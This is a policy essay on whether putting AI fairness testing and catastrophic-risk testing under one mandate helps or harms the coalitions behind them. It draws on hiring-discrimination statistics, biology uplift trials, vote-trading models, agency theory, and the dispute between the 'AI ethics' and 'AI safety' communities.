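# Whether combining fairness and catastrophic-risk testing in one mandate strengthens or erodes AI safety coalitions

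## The two kinds of testing and the ways to combine them

Fairness testing measures whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system treats groups of people differently in ways that harm some of them, for instance by rejecting one group's job applications more often than another's. Catastrophic-risk testing measures whether a system could contribute to mass harm, for example through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. A government that wants both can adopt a bundled mandate, which places them under one law, agency or programme, or a separated mandate, which gives each its own.

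Any testing body needs the support of a coalition of legislators, officials, researchers, companies, campaign groups and voters to be created and to keep going. Some people expect combining fairness and catastrophic-risk testing in one mandate to enlarge that coalition, and others expect it to break the coalition up.

The researchers and advocates involved fall into two loosely defined groups. The fairness community, often called "AI ethics", works mainly on harms that present systems already cause. The catastrophic-risk community, or "AI safety", works mainly on severe harms from more capable systems. Relations between the two have at times been hostile.

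Two government bodies also come up repeatedly. The US institute is the Commerce Department's testing body and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain set up the UK institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It had tested more than 30 advanced systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

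### One model, two tests

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose language model, and an employer uses it to sort job applications into "interview" and "reject". Two hundred people each from Group A and Group B apply, and the model selects 60 from Group A and 40 from Group B for interviews. The selection rates are 30 percent and 20 percent, a ratio of 20/30, or 0.67.

US law has a rule of thumb for interpreting that number. In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, and other federal agencies jointly adopted a set of hiring guidelines (EEOC, *Questions & Answers*). Under the guidelines' "four-fifths rule", which is still in force (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Four-fifths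 of 30 percent is 24 percent, so Group B needed 48 passes. It got 40, so the model fails the four-fifths rule.

The four-fifths rule is only a rough screen, and the same guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If only 50 people from each group had applied and the model had passed 15 and 10, the ratio would still be 0.67. But by a standard significance test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four, compared with about one time in fifty with 200 applicants per group. Agencies may decline to treat such a small-sample gap as adverse impact. With 10,000 applicants per group and selection rates of 30 and 27 percent, the ratio is 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule. Yet chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and agencies may still find adverse impact if the gap matters in practice. An employer whose screen fails the rule can defend it by showing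 that it is a valid guide to job performance, although the guidelines also call for a search for equally valid methods with less impact. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these existing requirements may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

The catastrophic-risk test of the same model measures "uplift", or how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Testers can't let amateurs build a weapon, so they use a proxy, a safer task that requires similar skills. The largest public example comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work out for themselves how to do a set of tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants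 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models finished the core sequence (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). On one task, growing cells, the group with models did better, 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Like the hiring test, the biology trial divides one success rate by another. The hiring ratio compares two groups of people who face the same model, while the uplift ratio compares similar people with and without the model. The warning sign is a ratio well below one in hiring and well above one in the biology trial. Hong and colleagues' main ratio was 0.79, but only nine participants finished, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting novices'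 success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. A later pooled analysis of all the tasks put the most likely effect at about a 1.4-fold improvement, again with a wide range.

Results differ with other proxies. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of work done entirely at a computer, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The UK institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus with a model as with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

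The model's date matters as well. Hong and colleagues used systems from mid-2025, and the same review describes newer evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from purchased DNA. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials, including a 2024 trial of 30 experts that found no significant uplift with Claude 3 and a later one that found 2.53-fold uplift with Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A null result from one proxy and one generation of models is therefore weak evidence about the next. Good trials are also slow. A senior author of the laboratory study, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noted that in-depth studies often do not fit into companies' release cycles.

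### Where the two tests differ

Fairness testers can work from records of real decisions, because any harm is already happening. Catastrophic-risk testers have to use a proxy to draw conclusions about an event that everyone hopes to prevent. That extra step gives sceptics more to dispute, however good the trial is.

It is tempting to conclude that fairness testing is the settled half of the pair. In its arithmetic it is. The four-fifths rule has been in use since 1978, whereas the US institute published its draft practices for measuring uplift only in November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until February 2027. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

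Politically, though, fairness testing is the more disputed of the two. The four-fifths rule comes from "disparate impact" law, under which unequal results can count as discrimination without proof of intent. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported that the Federal Trade Commission has renounced such cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and push companies to decide by race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidance on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring. Meanwhile, the same administration has kept tests for cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons in the US institute's mandate. A combined body in Washington would therefore run fairness tests, whose calculations are agreed but whose purpose is disputed, alongside catastrophic-risk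 tests, whose calculations are disputed but whose purpose the current administration accepts.

The people at risk also differ. In the hiring example, Group B would have had 20 more interviews if its applicants had been interviewed at Group A's rate. Those applicants belong to a group that can recognise its own interest and organise around it, and some may be able to sue. An engineered epidemic could harm nearly everyone, so hardly anyone has a particular reason to write to a legislator about it.

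The two kinds of testing also need different experts. A fairness test of a hiring tool needs statisticians, employment lawyers and specialists in personnel selection. For catastrophic risk, the US institute set up a taskforce that draws on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST. By May 2026 it included more than ten agencies. The expertise the two kinds share is in statistics and in the engineering needed to run a model thousands of times under controlled conditions.

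The two kinds of testing need different levels of secrecy, which may be the hardest difference to accommodate in one organisation. The hiring guidelines require employers to keep selection records available for inspection so that outsiders can check them. But a detailed account of which laboratory steps a model helped with, and how, could help someone misuse it. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI acknowledged that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Secrecy need not be total, since Hong and colleagues published their design and success rates in full. Still, a single body would need separate disclosure practices for each kind of testing, with security-cleared staff working apart from public auditors.

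### Four levels of combination

People who argue about "combining" the two kinds of testing often mean different things. A combined statute covers both. A combined agency does both, whatever laws it works under. In a combined test programme, the same team puts the same model through both sets of tests, perhaps with shared software and one final report. In a combined campaign alliance, fairness groups and catastrophic-risk groups lobby together.

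The two kinds of testing can be combined in a statute, an agency or a coalition, and a choice at one level leaves the others open. A single statute can assign testing for hiring discrimination to a civil rights agency and testing for bioweapons risks to a security agency. Two statutes can give their separate tasks to one agency, which may then keep the teams separate. Campaigners can form an alliance to pass two separate bills, or fight each other over a joint one.

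The US institute, for example, ran tests for years without a statute of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the institute in law. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* do not include fairness testing, so the United States currently separates the two kinds of testing at the agency level. Separate organisations can also cooperate on methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union that has agreed guidance on how to evaluate AI, although each member answers to its own government.

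Evidence about one level is therefore a poor guide to another. A quarrel between researchers is relevant to the campaign alliance, but it may not help a legislator judge whether one agency could house both teams.

### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that bundling strengthens the coalition. It allows logrolling, in which two groups each back the other's proposal and both pass. It may also build legitimacy, meaning acceptance of an agency's authority even by people who dislike a particular finding, because catching an unfair hiring tool gives the agency a result to show the public, which it lacks when it succeeds in preventing a catastrophe. The two kinds of testing could also share access to models. The US institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, and a fairness tester would want much the same access. Finally,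 a body with two constituencies still has one to defend it when the other loses influence.

The rival hypothesis is that combining the two kinds of testing erodes the coalition. The fairness part may act as a poison pill, a provision that loses a proposal more votes than it gains. After enactment, an opponent of fairness testing can damage both programmes by attacking their shared budget. The supporters may also fall out. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes some researchers who called long-term worries a distraction from real problems, and some who thought long-term concerns were far more important than near-term ones. Two such groups inside one agency would compete for the same money, and there may not be much, since the US institute gets $10 million a year. A voter who thinks the fairness results are political may also stop believing the biosecurity results.

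These mechanisms can all operate at once, and the dispute is about their net effect. Suppose a bill on catastrophic-risk testing has 46 supporters in a legislature of 100 members. If adding a fairness clause attracts ten members and loses four supporters, the bill has 52 votes and passes. If it attracts four and loses ten, the bill has only 40. The same clause can be a logroll in one chamber and a poison pill in another, or change from one to the other after an election.

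### Three outcomes

"Strengthen" and "erode" could refer to whether a mandate is enacted, whether it stays in place, or whether people believe its findings, and each question needs its own evidence.

The strongest evidence on whether bundling helps a bill pass would come from two similar bills, one bundled and one narrow, put before the same legislators at about the same time. More votes for the bundled bill would favour the strengthening hypothesis. Legislators' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because a member who opposes all AI regulation may use the fairness clause as a convenient objection. If such members still vote no after the clause is removed, the clause was not the reason they opposed the bill.

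Whether a testing body has kept its mandate can be judged by its budget, its staff, and its survival through a change of government. The erosion hypothesis predicts that bodies with combined mandates lose more than comparable narrow ones when a hostile party takes power, while the strengthening hypothesis predicts that their extra defenders limit the damage. A narrow mandate clearly does not guarantee protection. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the US institute had no permanent leader and no longer published its research, although its mandate by then centred on national security. This is evidence against the simplest version of the erosion hypothesis, but it is limited because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same institute with a fairness programme.

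Belief is the hardest of the three to observe. A useful study would measure how much people who reject an agency's fairness findings trust a biosecurity finding when it comes from that agency and when it comes from a separate one. Lower trust in the finding from the shared agency would support the erosion hypothesis. If fairness work instead made the agency's biosecurity warnings more credible to people who had been indifferent to them, that would support bundling. But disbelief has other causes. According to the same Associated Press story, officials at the US institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. That worry would apply equally to a body that had never tested for fairness.

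## What theories of coalitions and agencies predict

A fairness clause attracts some legislators to a bill and puts off others. In a simple voting model, the number of votes the bill gets depends on how strongly each member feels. The model has a 100-seat chamber where a bill needs 51 votes to pass. Each member gives each kind of testing a score, positive if they want it and negative if they don't, and votes for a bill if the scores for the testing it requires add up to more than zero.

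### Voting on a package

In case one, thirty "safety-first" members score catastrophic-risk testing at +3 and fairness testing at −1. Thirty "fairness-first" members have the reverse scores, and forty opponents dislike both. Each proposal alone gets 30 votes and fails. A bill combining them is worth +2 to every safety-first and fairness-first member, so it passes 60 to 40.

Combining fairness and catastrophic-risk testing in one mandate is a form of logrolling. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) calls such bundling implicit logrolling, and calls it explicit when members swap votes on separate bills. Explicit swaps depend on trust, because fairness-first members could accept help with their own bill and then vote against the catastrophic-risk bill. In laboratory experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy, which Casella and Macé describe, participants returned favours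 only some of the time, and issues that came up early passed more often than later ones. *Simple Majority Voting* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) explains why trades are unlikely in an ordinary referendum: with a secret ballot nobody can check that a partner kept a promise, and nobody knows when the next chance to repay will come. Legislators usually vote in public and meet again, which makes promises easier to check and repay, and a single bill removes the need for trust until it becomes law.

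The forty opponents lose from the trade. Riker and Brams (1973) showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* that trades help the traders but can harm everyone else. If each opponent in case one loses 1 point on each programme, the chamber as a whole still gains, because 120 points are gained and 80 lost. If each loses 2 points per programme, the loss is 160 and the chamber is worse off, yet the vote is 60 to 40 either way. A successful package is therefore evidence that its sponsors built a coalition, but it is little evidence of whether the policy is good.

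In case two, 35 members want both kinds of testing, 25 swing members score catastrophic-risk testing at +2 and fairness testing at −1, and 40 members oppose both. Catastrophic-risk testing alone gets 60 votes, and fairness testing alone gets 35. The package also gets 60, because the swing members still give it a net score of +1.

Now suppose fairness testing becomes a partisan symbol and the swing members' score for it drops to −4. The package is then worth −2 to them and gets only 35 votes. If it is already law, a bill to repeal it passes 65 to 35, even though catastrophic-risk testing alone would still have 60 supporters.

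The swing members opposed fairness testing all along, so a vote on a separate fairness bill would have gone 35 to 65 both before and after their views hardened. That vote could not have shown that the package was in danger. Predicting the vote on a package requires knowing how much members dislike one half compared with how much they want the other.

| Votes in favour (51 needed) | Catastrophic-risk testing alone | Fairness testing alone | Both in one bill |
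|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Case two, swing members score fairness at −1 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| Case two, swing members score fairness at −4 | 60 | 35 | 35 |
| Case one with every score reversed | 70 | 70 | 40 |

The last row shows a situation that the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out in 1972, according to Casella and Macé. Two proposals with majority support can fail as a package if a different minority strongly opposes each one. Here, thirty members mildly favour fairness testing and strongly oppose catastrophic-risk testing, and another thirty have the opposite preferences. Together they defeat the package, although each part would have passed alone with 70 votes.

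### The general condition

If a member scores catastrophic-risk testing at *c* and fairness testing at *f*, the member votes for the package when *c* + *f* is above zero. Compared with a narrow catastrophic-risk bill, the fairness clause gains members who dislike catastrophic-risk testing but want fairness testing more strongly. It loses members who want catastrophic-risk testing but dislike fairness testing more strongly. So:

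votes for the package = votes for the narrow bill + members gained − members lost

In case one, the total is 30 + 30 − 0 = 60. In case two, it starts at 60 + 0 − 0 = 60 and falls to 60 + 0 − 25 = 35 after the swing members' views harden. A poison pill changes the result only if it takes the total below 51.

Sponsors of a narrow bill that already has a safe majority have little to gain from adding a fairness clause. Sponsors who are short of votes need a partner, but it doesn't have to be the fairness community. They could instead offer money for cyber-defence or a laboratory in a wavering member's district. A bundled mandate should therefore be compared with the best alternative deal as well as with the narrow bill.

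The size of the fairness clause also matters. Casella and Macé describe work by Câmara and Eguia on agenda setters, who decide what goes into each bill and can cut issues into slices before bundling them. If the swing members' dislike of fairness testing shrinks in proportion to the programme, they lose 1.6 points instead of 4 from a programme 40 percent of the original size, and they go back to supporting the package. Slicing won't win over members who object to any federal fairness testing. Câmara and Eguia also showed that an agenda setter can use slicing to pass a set of bills that leaves every voter worse off.

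### Who controls the order of votes

The package that wins 60 votes in case one is vulnerable to amendment. Safety-first members prefer catastrophic-risk testing alone, worth +3, to the package, worth +2, and opponents prefer one programme to two. If everyone voted on their immediate preferences, an amendment deleting the fairness clause would pass 70 to 30, and the testing-only bill would then fail with 30 votes. Majorities therefore prefer the package to nothing, the testing-only bill to the package, and nothing to the testing-only bill.

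Miller, in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, connects logrolling with voting cycles in general. If the bills are yes-or-no questions, members' views on one do not depend on whether the other passes, and a majority can gain by logrolling, then every possible outcome would lose a majority vote to some other outcome.

Safety-first members can protect the deal by looking ahead and voting against deleting the fairness programme, so that the deletion fails 40 to 60. But they have to do this every year, because each annual budget is a chance to cut the programme by itself. If they give in once, fairness-first members have no reason left to defend catastrophic-risk testing, and its repeal passes 70 to 30.

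Opponents can also use fairness testing to defeat a bill. In case two, once the swing members' views have hardened, the narrow bill has 60 votes. Suppose an opponent moves to add a fairness programme. If all 40 opponents vote for the amendment along with the 35 members who sincerely want it, it passes 75 to 25. The amended bill then fails 35 to 65, because the 25 swing members join the opponents in voting against it. The 35 can prevent this only by voting against an amendment they agree with, and they would then have to explain that vote to fairness campaigners.

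Killer amendments, which cause the defeat of bills that would otherwise pass, seem to be uncommon. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched US House votes from 1953 to 2004 for bills that members amended and then defeated, and found five that fit the description. Legislators may usually recognize such amendments in time to avoid them. But the search could not detect a clause that was in the bill from its first draft, or a bill that leaders never brought to the floor because they expected it to lose.

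Foresight should also help after the package becomes law. If repeal threatens, the 35 members who want both programmes can offer to drop fairness testing, and the narrower law keeps its 60 votes. Catastrophic-risk testing is lost only if opponents control which motions reach the floor, or if the 35 would rather lose both programmes than abandon their allies.

### Vetoes, lobbying and party cues

The model has one chamber and no president. In the United States, overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 votes out of 100 if everyone votes. A president who wanted catastrophic-risk testing but strongly disliked fairness testing could therefore veto the package, which has only 60 votes, and sign the narrow bill. A veto can also protect a law that has lost its majority. In case two, the 65 votes for repeal are not enough to override a president who supports the package.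 A bundled mandate could survive this way for years and then be repealed soon after an election.

Parties that can each veto a bill have to negotiate. Sebenius's *Negotiation arithmetic* examines how adding or removing issues changes the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding an issue can create or enlarge the zone if the parties care most about different things, but it can also shrink or destroy it. Suppose the leaders of one chamber score like safety-first members and the leaders of the other like fairness-first members. They can agree on the package but on neither part alone. If a president scores catastrophic-risk testing at +2 and fairness testing at −4, no deal remains, because the president rejects the package and the fairness-first leaders reject a bill with catastrophic-risk testing alone. They would need a further issue to trade.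 Sebenius also warned that extra issues bring complexity, unforeseen connections and higher bargaining costs.

In the model, strength of feeling matters only if it changes whether a member's total is positive or negative, so a mild supporter and a passionate one each cast one vote. Outside the chamber, passionate people donate, testify and call legislators. A fairness clause could bring civil rights organisations into the campaign and help the bill more than the votes it adds directly, or it could give companies a second reason to lobby against the bill.

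The model also treats scores as fixed, but many members take cues from party leaders. If the 25 swing members in case two belong to one party, a speech by a party leader, perhaps prompted by the fairness clause, could lower all their scores within a week. The package fails if it loses ten of them.

Finally, a member may value the two programmes together at less than the sum of their separate scores if they think a fairness office would make biosecurity findings less believable, or at more if they expect the programmes to share costs. These judgements depend on how officials would run a combined body.

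### Measurable work and neglected work

Economists treat a public agency as an "agent" working for a "principal", such as a legislature, which cannot see everything the agent does. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* examines agents with several tasks, some of which the principal can measure more accurately than others. Because the principal rewards the results it can measure, effort on the well-measured tasks raises the agent's reward more reliably. If the tasks compete for the agent's time, the agent puts less effort into the badly measured ones. If work on one task makes another easier, the conflict shrinks and the agent does both better.

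The argument might apply to a testing body whose budget committee gives it an extra $10,000 for each published result. A fairness tester completes ten public audits in a year, while a catastrophic-risk tester completes one classified report that the committee never sees. Moving one employee from catastrophic-risk work to fairness work would bring in another $100,000 a year, so even a director who worries a great deal about pandemics would have a reason to do it.

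By this reasoning, fairness testing would crowd out catastrophic-risk testing, but the direction of an agency's drift depends on what its principal rewards. The present US administration favours the security tests, so a combined body under it would have good reason to let its fairness work lapse, even if the results of that work were easy to measure.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this theory to US federal agencies. He argued that agencies are most likely to neglect a secondary goal that interferes with their main one and that outsiders cannot easily measure. An agency could in principle fix this by inventing better measures, but its history and its need for employees committed to the main mission get in the way. His principal example is the US Forest Service, which critics accused of favouring timber production.

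The history and staff of the host agency therefore matter as much as measurability. Biosecurity and cyber specialists given a fairness programme would probably treat it as secondary, and a civil rights agency given bioweapons tests might treat those as secondary too.

Biber's warning applies only partly to AI testing, though. Loggers and conservationists want opposite things for the same trees, but auditing a hiring tool for bias doesn't make an AI-enabled epidemic more likely. Fairness and catastrophic-risk testing compete mainly for staff, computing time and the director's attention. More money would ease that competition, but it couldn't resolve the conflict over a forest.

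### Focused missions

Public officials seldom earn bonuses, so much of their motivation comes from their careers. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models officials who work hard because good results persuade outsiders that they are talented. The more missions an agency has, the less outsiders can learn about the people in charge from any one result, so officials gain less from extra effort. The problem is worse when the mission is "fuzzy", meaning outsiders aren't sure which goals the agency is really pursuing. The paper also concludes that agencies with several missions get less autonomy.

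Tirole later summarised the finding as "grasp all, lose all". In *Socially Responsible Agencies* (Tirole, 2023) he applied it to proposals that central banks should fight climate change and that competition authorities should pursue social goals. The head of an agency with several missions can excuse failure at one by pointing to work on another. If a combined testing body were criticised for missing a cyberattack capability, its head could say that it had spent the year auditing hiring tools, and a legislator would find it hard to tell whether that was a valid explanation. The theory predicts that legislators would respond by adding reporting duties and giving the body less freedom to choose what to test.

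Tirole also described "mission substitution", in which an agency given a new mission without new money takes resources from its old one, especially when the new mission matters to politicians who influence its leaders' careers. He added that an agency risks its independence when it takes on politically contested issues. That warning applies most strongly to formally independent bodies. A narrow mandate protects the US institute less than it protects a central bank, because the institute is part of a government department.

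A combined agency can adopt part of the remedy. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole found that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives, and an agency can put specialists in separate divisions, each with its own head and published goals. A combined agency with one undivided staff and one general score for "trustworthy AI" would have the full problem.

### Reputation with several audiences

An agency also depends on what outsiders think of it. Carpenter and Krause (2011), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an agency's reputation as the beliefs its audiences hold about its abilities, intentions, history and mission, and they link it to the agency's autonomy.

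Suppose a combined body announces that a popular hiring model fails the four-fifths rule. Civil rights groups think better of the body. Legislators who regard disparate impact as a quota system think worse of it, and the model's developer may become less willing to give it early access to its next system. Biosecurity officials probably have no view. The next month the body reports that the same developer's model helps novices grow dangerous viruses. The hostile legislators discount this warning if they judge the body as a whole, but if they judge its work area by area, they may believe the warning and still dispute the hiring audit.

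The theory does not settle which of these will happen. A combined body has more audiences, so it has more potential defenders but also more ways to offend someone. Its prospects depend on how far opinion about one half of its mandate spreads to the other, and in which direction.

### The case for breadth

The economic theories mostly favour narrow agencies, but they concentrate on effort and accountability. A narrow agency can still lose its funding because too few people care about it. In case one, catastrophic-risk testing exists only because fairness-first members voted for it. A modest loss of effort may be acceptable if the alternative is no testing body.

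The second argument is that the two kinds of testing can share work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, they are complements where they use the same model access, software and statistical skill, which a single agency pays for only once. In *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), Carrigan accepts that uncertainty about which goal comes first harms an agency with competing missions. But he uses a formal model to show that combining the missions can still be better than separating them if the underlying tasks need coordination, and that coordination matters more in the same circumstances where ambiguity does more damage. The argument is stronger for a shared evaluation platform than for the rest of the testing, because a laboratory trial with volunteers and a review of hiring records need little coordination with each other.

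A broader mandate may also help protect an agency from capture, in which the companies it oversees come to steer it. A catastrophic-risk tester deals with a handful of developers, depends on them for access and keeps many of its results secret, so few outsiders would notice if it became too friendly with them. A fairness programme brings in workers, civil rights lawyers and journalists who have their own reasons to watch the agency, though they might see little of its classified work. The same few developers also supply the models for both programmes, so a company that resented a public audit could retaliate by delaying access to its next system for biosecurity tests.

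A broad mandate also adapts more easily. Tirole concedes that an agency with a narrow mission may be right to exceed its powers in an emergency that nobody foresaw. AI changes quickly, so a statute that lists today's dangers might omit one that matters in three years. But broad wording about severe risks would address this without a fairness programme.

### Designs between one mandate and two

Biber doubted that splitting agencies was a general solution, because many goals are too closely connected to separate. He also noted that even a narrow agency must follow government-wide rules, such as those on freedom of information. Several arrangements lie between full merger and full separation.

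One agency could have two divisions, each with its own budget line, expert staff and published goals. Fixed budgets are a mild form of a solution Biber discusses, in which Congress makes a difficult trade-off itself instead of leaving it to the agency. They prevent mission substitution because the director cannot move money from one division to the other. But a quarrel about one division can still damage the whole agency, because the divisions share a name and a head.

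A bigger step is to have one laboratory serve two separate mandates. The laboratory holds the computing equipment, access agreements and testing software. A civil rights agency commissions fairness tests under one statute, and a security agency commissions catastrophic-risk tests under another. Each agency draws its own conclusions from the laboratory's measurements, defends them in public and publishes what its rules allow.

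In the voting model, separate statutes protect a programme that has its own majority but leave one without a majority open to repeal. In case two, after the swing members turn against fairness testing, legislators can repeal the fairness statute 65 to 35 and leave the catastrophic-risk statute in place with its 60 supporters. In case one, each statute has only 30 supporters when it comes up separately, so both fall. Sponsors in case one could add a clause that stops funding for one programme if the other ends. This would restore the deal but also the danger of losing both programmes, and a later legislature could repeal the clause.

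A third group of designs keeps two agencies and gives one a say in the other's work. In Biber's "agency as lobbyist" model, a civil rights agency could comment on a security agency's test plans but not change them. Comments add little burden but are easy to ignore. In the "agency as regulator" model, the civil rights agency could block the release of results or the approval of a system until a fairness check was complete. Blocking power makes fairness harder to neglect, but it leads to delay and lawsuits, and it would bring the political dispute over fairness back into every catastrophic-risk decision.

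Tirole mentions an alternative from his work with Dewatripont, in which separate agencies each argue for one goal and a referee, such as a prime minister, decides. That suits a dispute over whether to release a particular model, but it is less useful for routine testing, where the agencies would disagree mostly about money and seldom about a model.

Every shared arrangement also needs someone to settle priorities. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, describe coordination as an inevitable challenge when Congress gives related powers to several agencies. Biber noted that a new body set up to coordinate specialised agencies would itself have to reconcile their conflicting goals. A shared laboratory would face such a conflict when both clients wanted the same computers in the week before a major model release. Each statute could fund a fixed share of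 the laboratory's capacity in advance, but some of it would sit idle when one client had nothing to test.

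## How divided the two research communities are

A shared laboratory, and a joint campaign to create one, would work better if the fairness and catastrophic-risk communities got along. They have argued in public for about a decade, and two recent studies of research papers have tried to measure how far apart they are.

### Presentists, futurists and two open letters

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, divided AI experts into "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative future AI. He traced these views to different starting points. Many futurists start from the ethical view that all lives count equally, including future ones. Since there could be far more future lives, they conclude that even a small chance of extinction outweighs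 most other problems. Presentists tend to distrust speculation and prefer problems they can examine now. Baum found it ironic that a belief in equality leads some people to oppose racial bias and others to pass over it.

He proposed dividing the field instead into "societalists", who would develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who would develop it for its scientific interest. This would put many presentists and futurists on the same side. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh made a related appeal in 2019, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argued that policies and collaborations formed around today's problems could affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on today's problems could use the forecasting done by those focused on the long term.

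Prunkl and Whittlestone doubted that time was the real difference between the two communities. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" to cover four separate questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how soon the effects arrive, how certain the effects are, and how extreme they are. A current system that entrenches inequality for generations is near-term on the first question and long-term on the second. This matters for testing because a hiring audit and a biology uplift trial can examine the same existing model and differ mainly in how certain and how extreme the harm is.

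The argument intensified in 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, published a letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it within days. In May more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

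The best-known reply to the March letter came from the DAIR institute (Distributed AI Research), which Timnit Gebru founded. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype". ("Stochastic Parrots" is the informal name of their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.)

### The distraction argument

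Gebru and colleagues objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and addressed none of the harms already under way. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They blamed this focus on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, had already written in 2016 that worry about superintelligence distracted from discrimination by existing systems. In an August 2023 Scientific American article, DAIR's Alex Hanna and a co-author urged policymakers to rely on solid scholarship about AI's harms instead of a "fantasy of all-powerful machines".

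The argument depends on two claims, that catastrophic risks are imaginary and that attention to them comes at the expense of present harms. The first has become harder to defend, whatever one thinks of superintelligence, because at least one trial with real people has found substantial uplift from an existing model. Some fairness advocates now argue differently. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, write that they take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions undermine effective governance. AlgorithmWatch is a different organisation from DAIR, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but a catastrophic-risk campaigner could negotiate with this position.

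Survey experiments have tested whether attention is a fixed quantity. Baum thought that advocacy by either side could raise general interest in the effects of AI. This is more plausible for public debate, which can grow, than for an agency with a fixed budget, where the two programmes would compete for the same money. The distraction argument is therefore a stronger objection to a combined mandate without new money than to newspaper coverage.

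In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) suggest evaluating particular risks separately from the politics of risk. Someone could accept a laboratory finding about viruses and still believe that technology companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound impressive. The 2023 dispute often treated those two judgements as one.

### The dilution complaint

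The main grievance on the catastrophic-risk side is that the term "AI safety" has become too broad. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, interviewed several people who thought so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on extinction risk, wanted different names for preventing extinction and for making banks' AI lend fairly, because "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks". He also guessed that bias researchers were broadening the term to kill off work on extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked only that people be more precise about which danger they meant. Someone who had attended a White House advisory committee meeting told Albergotti they worried that "AI safety" would become synonymous with "woke AI".

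Alondra Nelson, who led the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition of AI safety, and that the UK institute was the newcomer trying to narrow it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that if safety means preventing harm from AI, then fairness work is safety work, and that people should judge each effort on its merits instead of drawing arbitrary boundaries.

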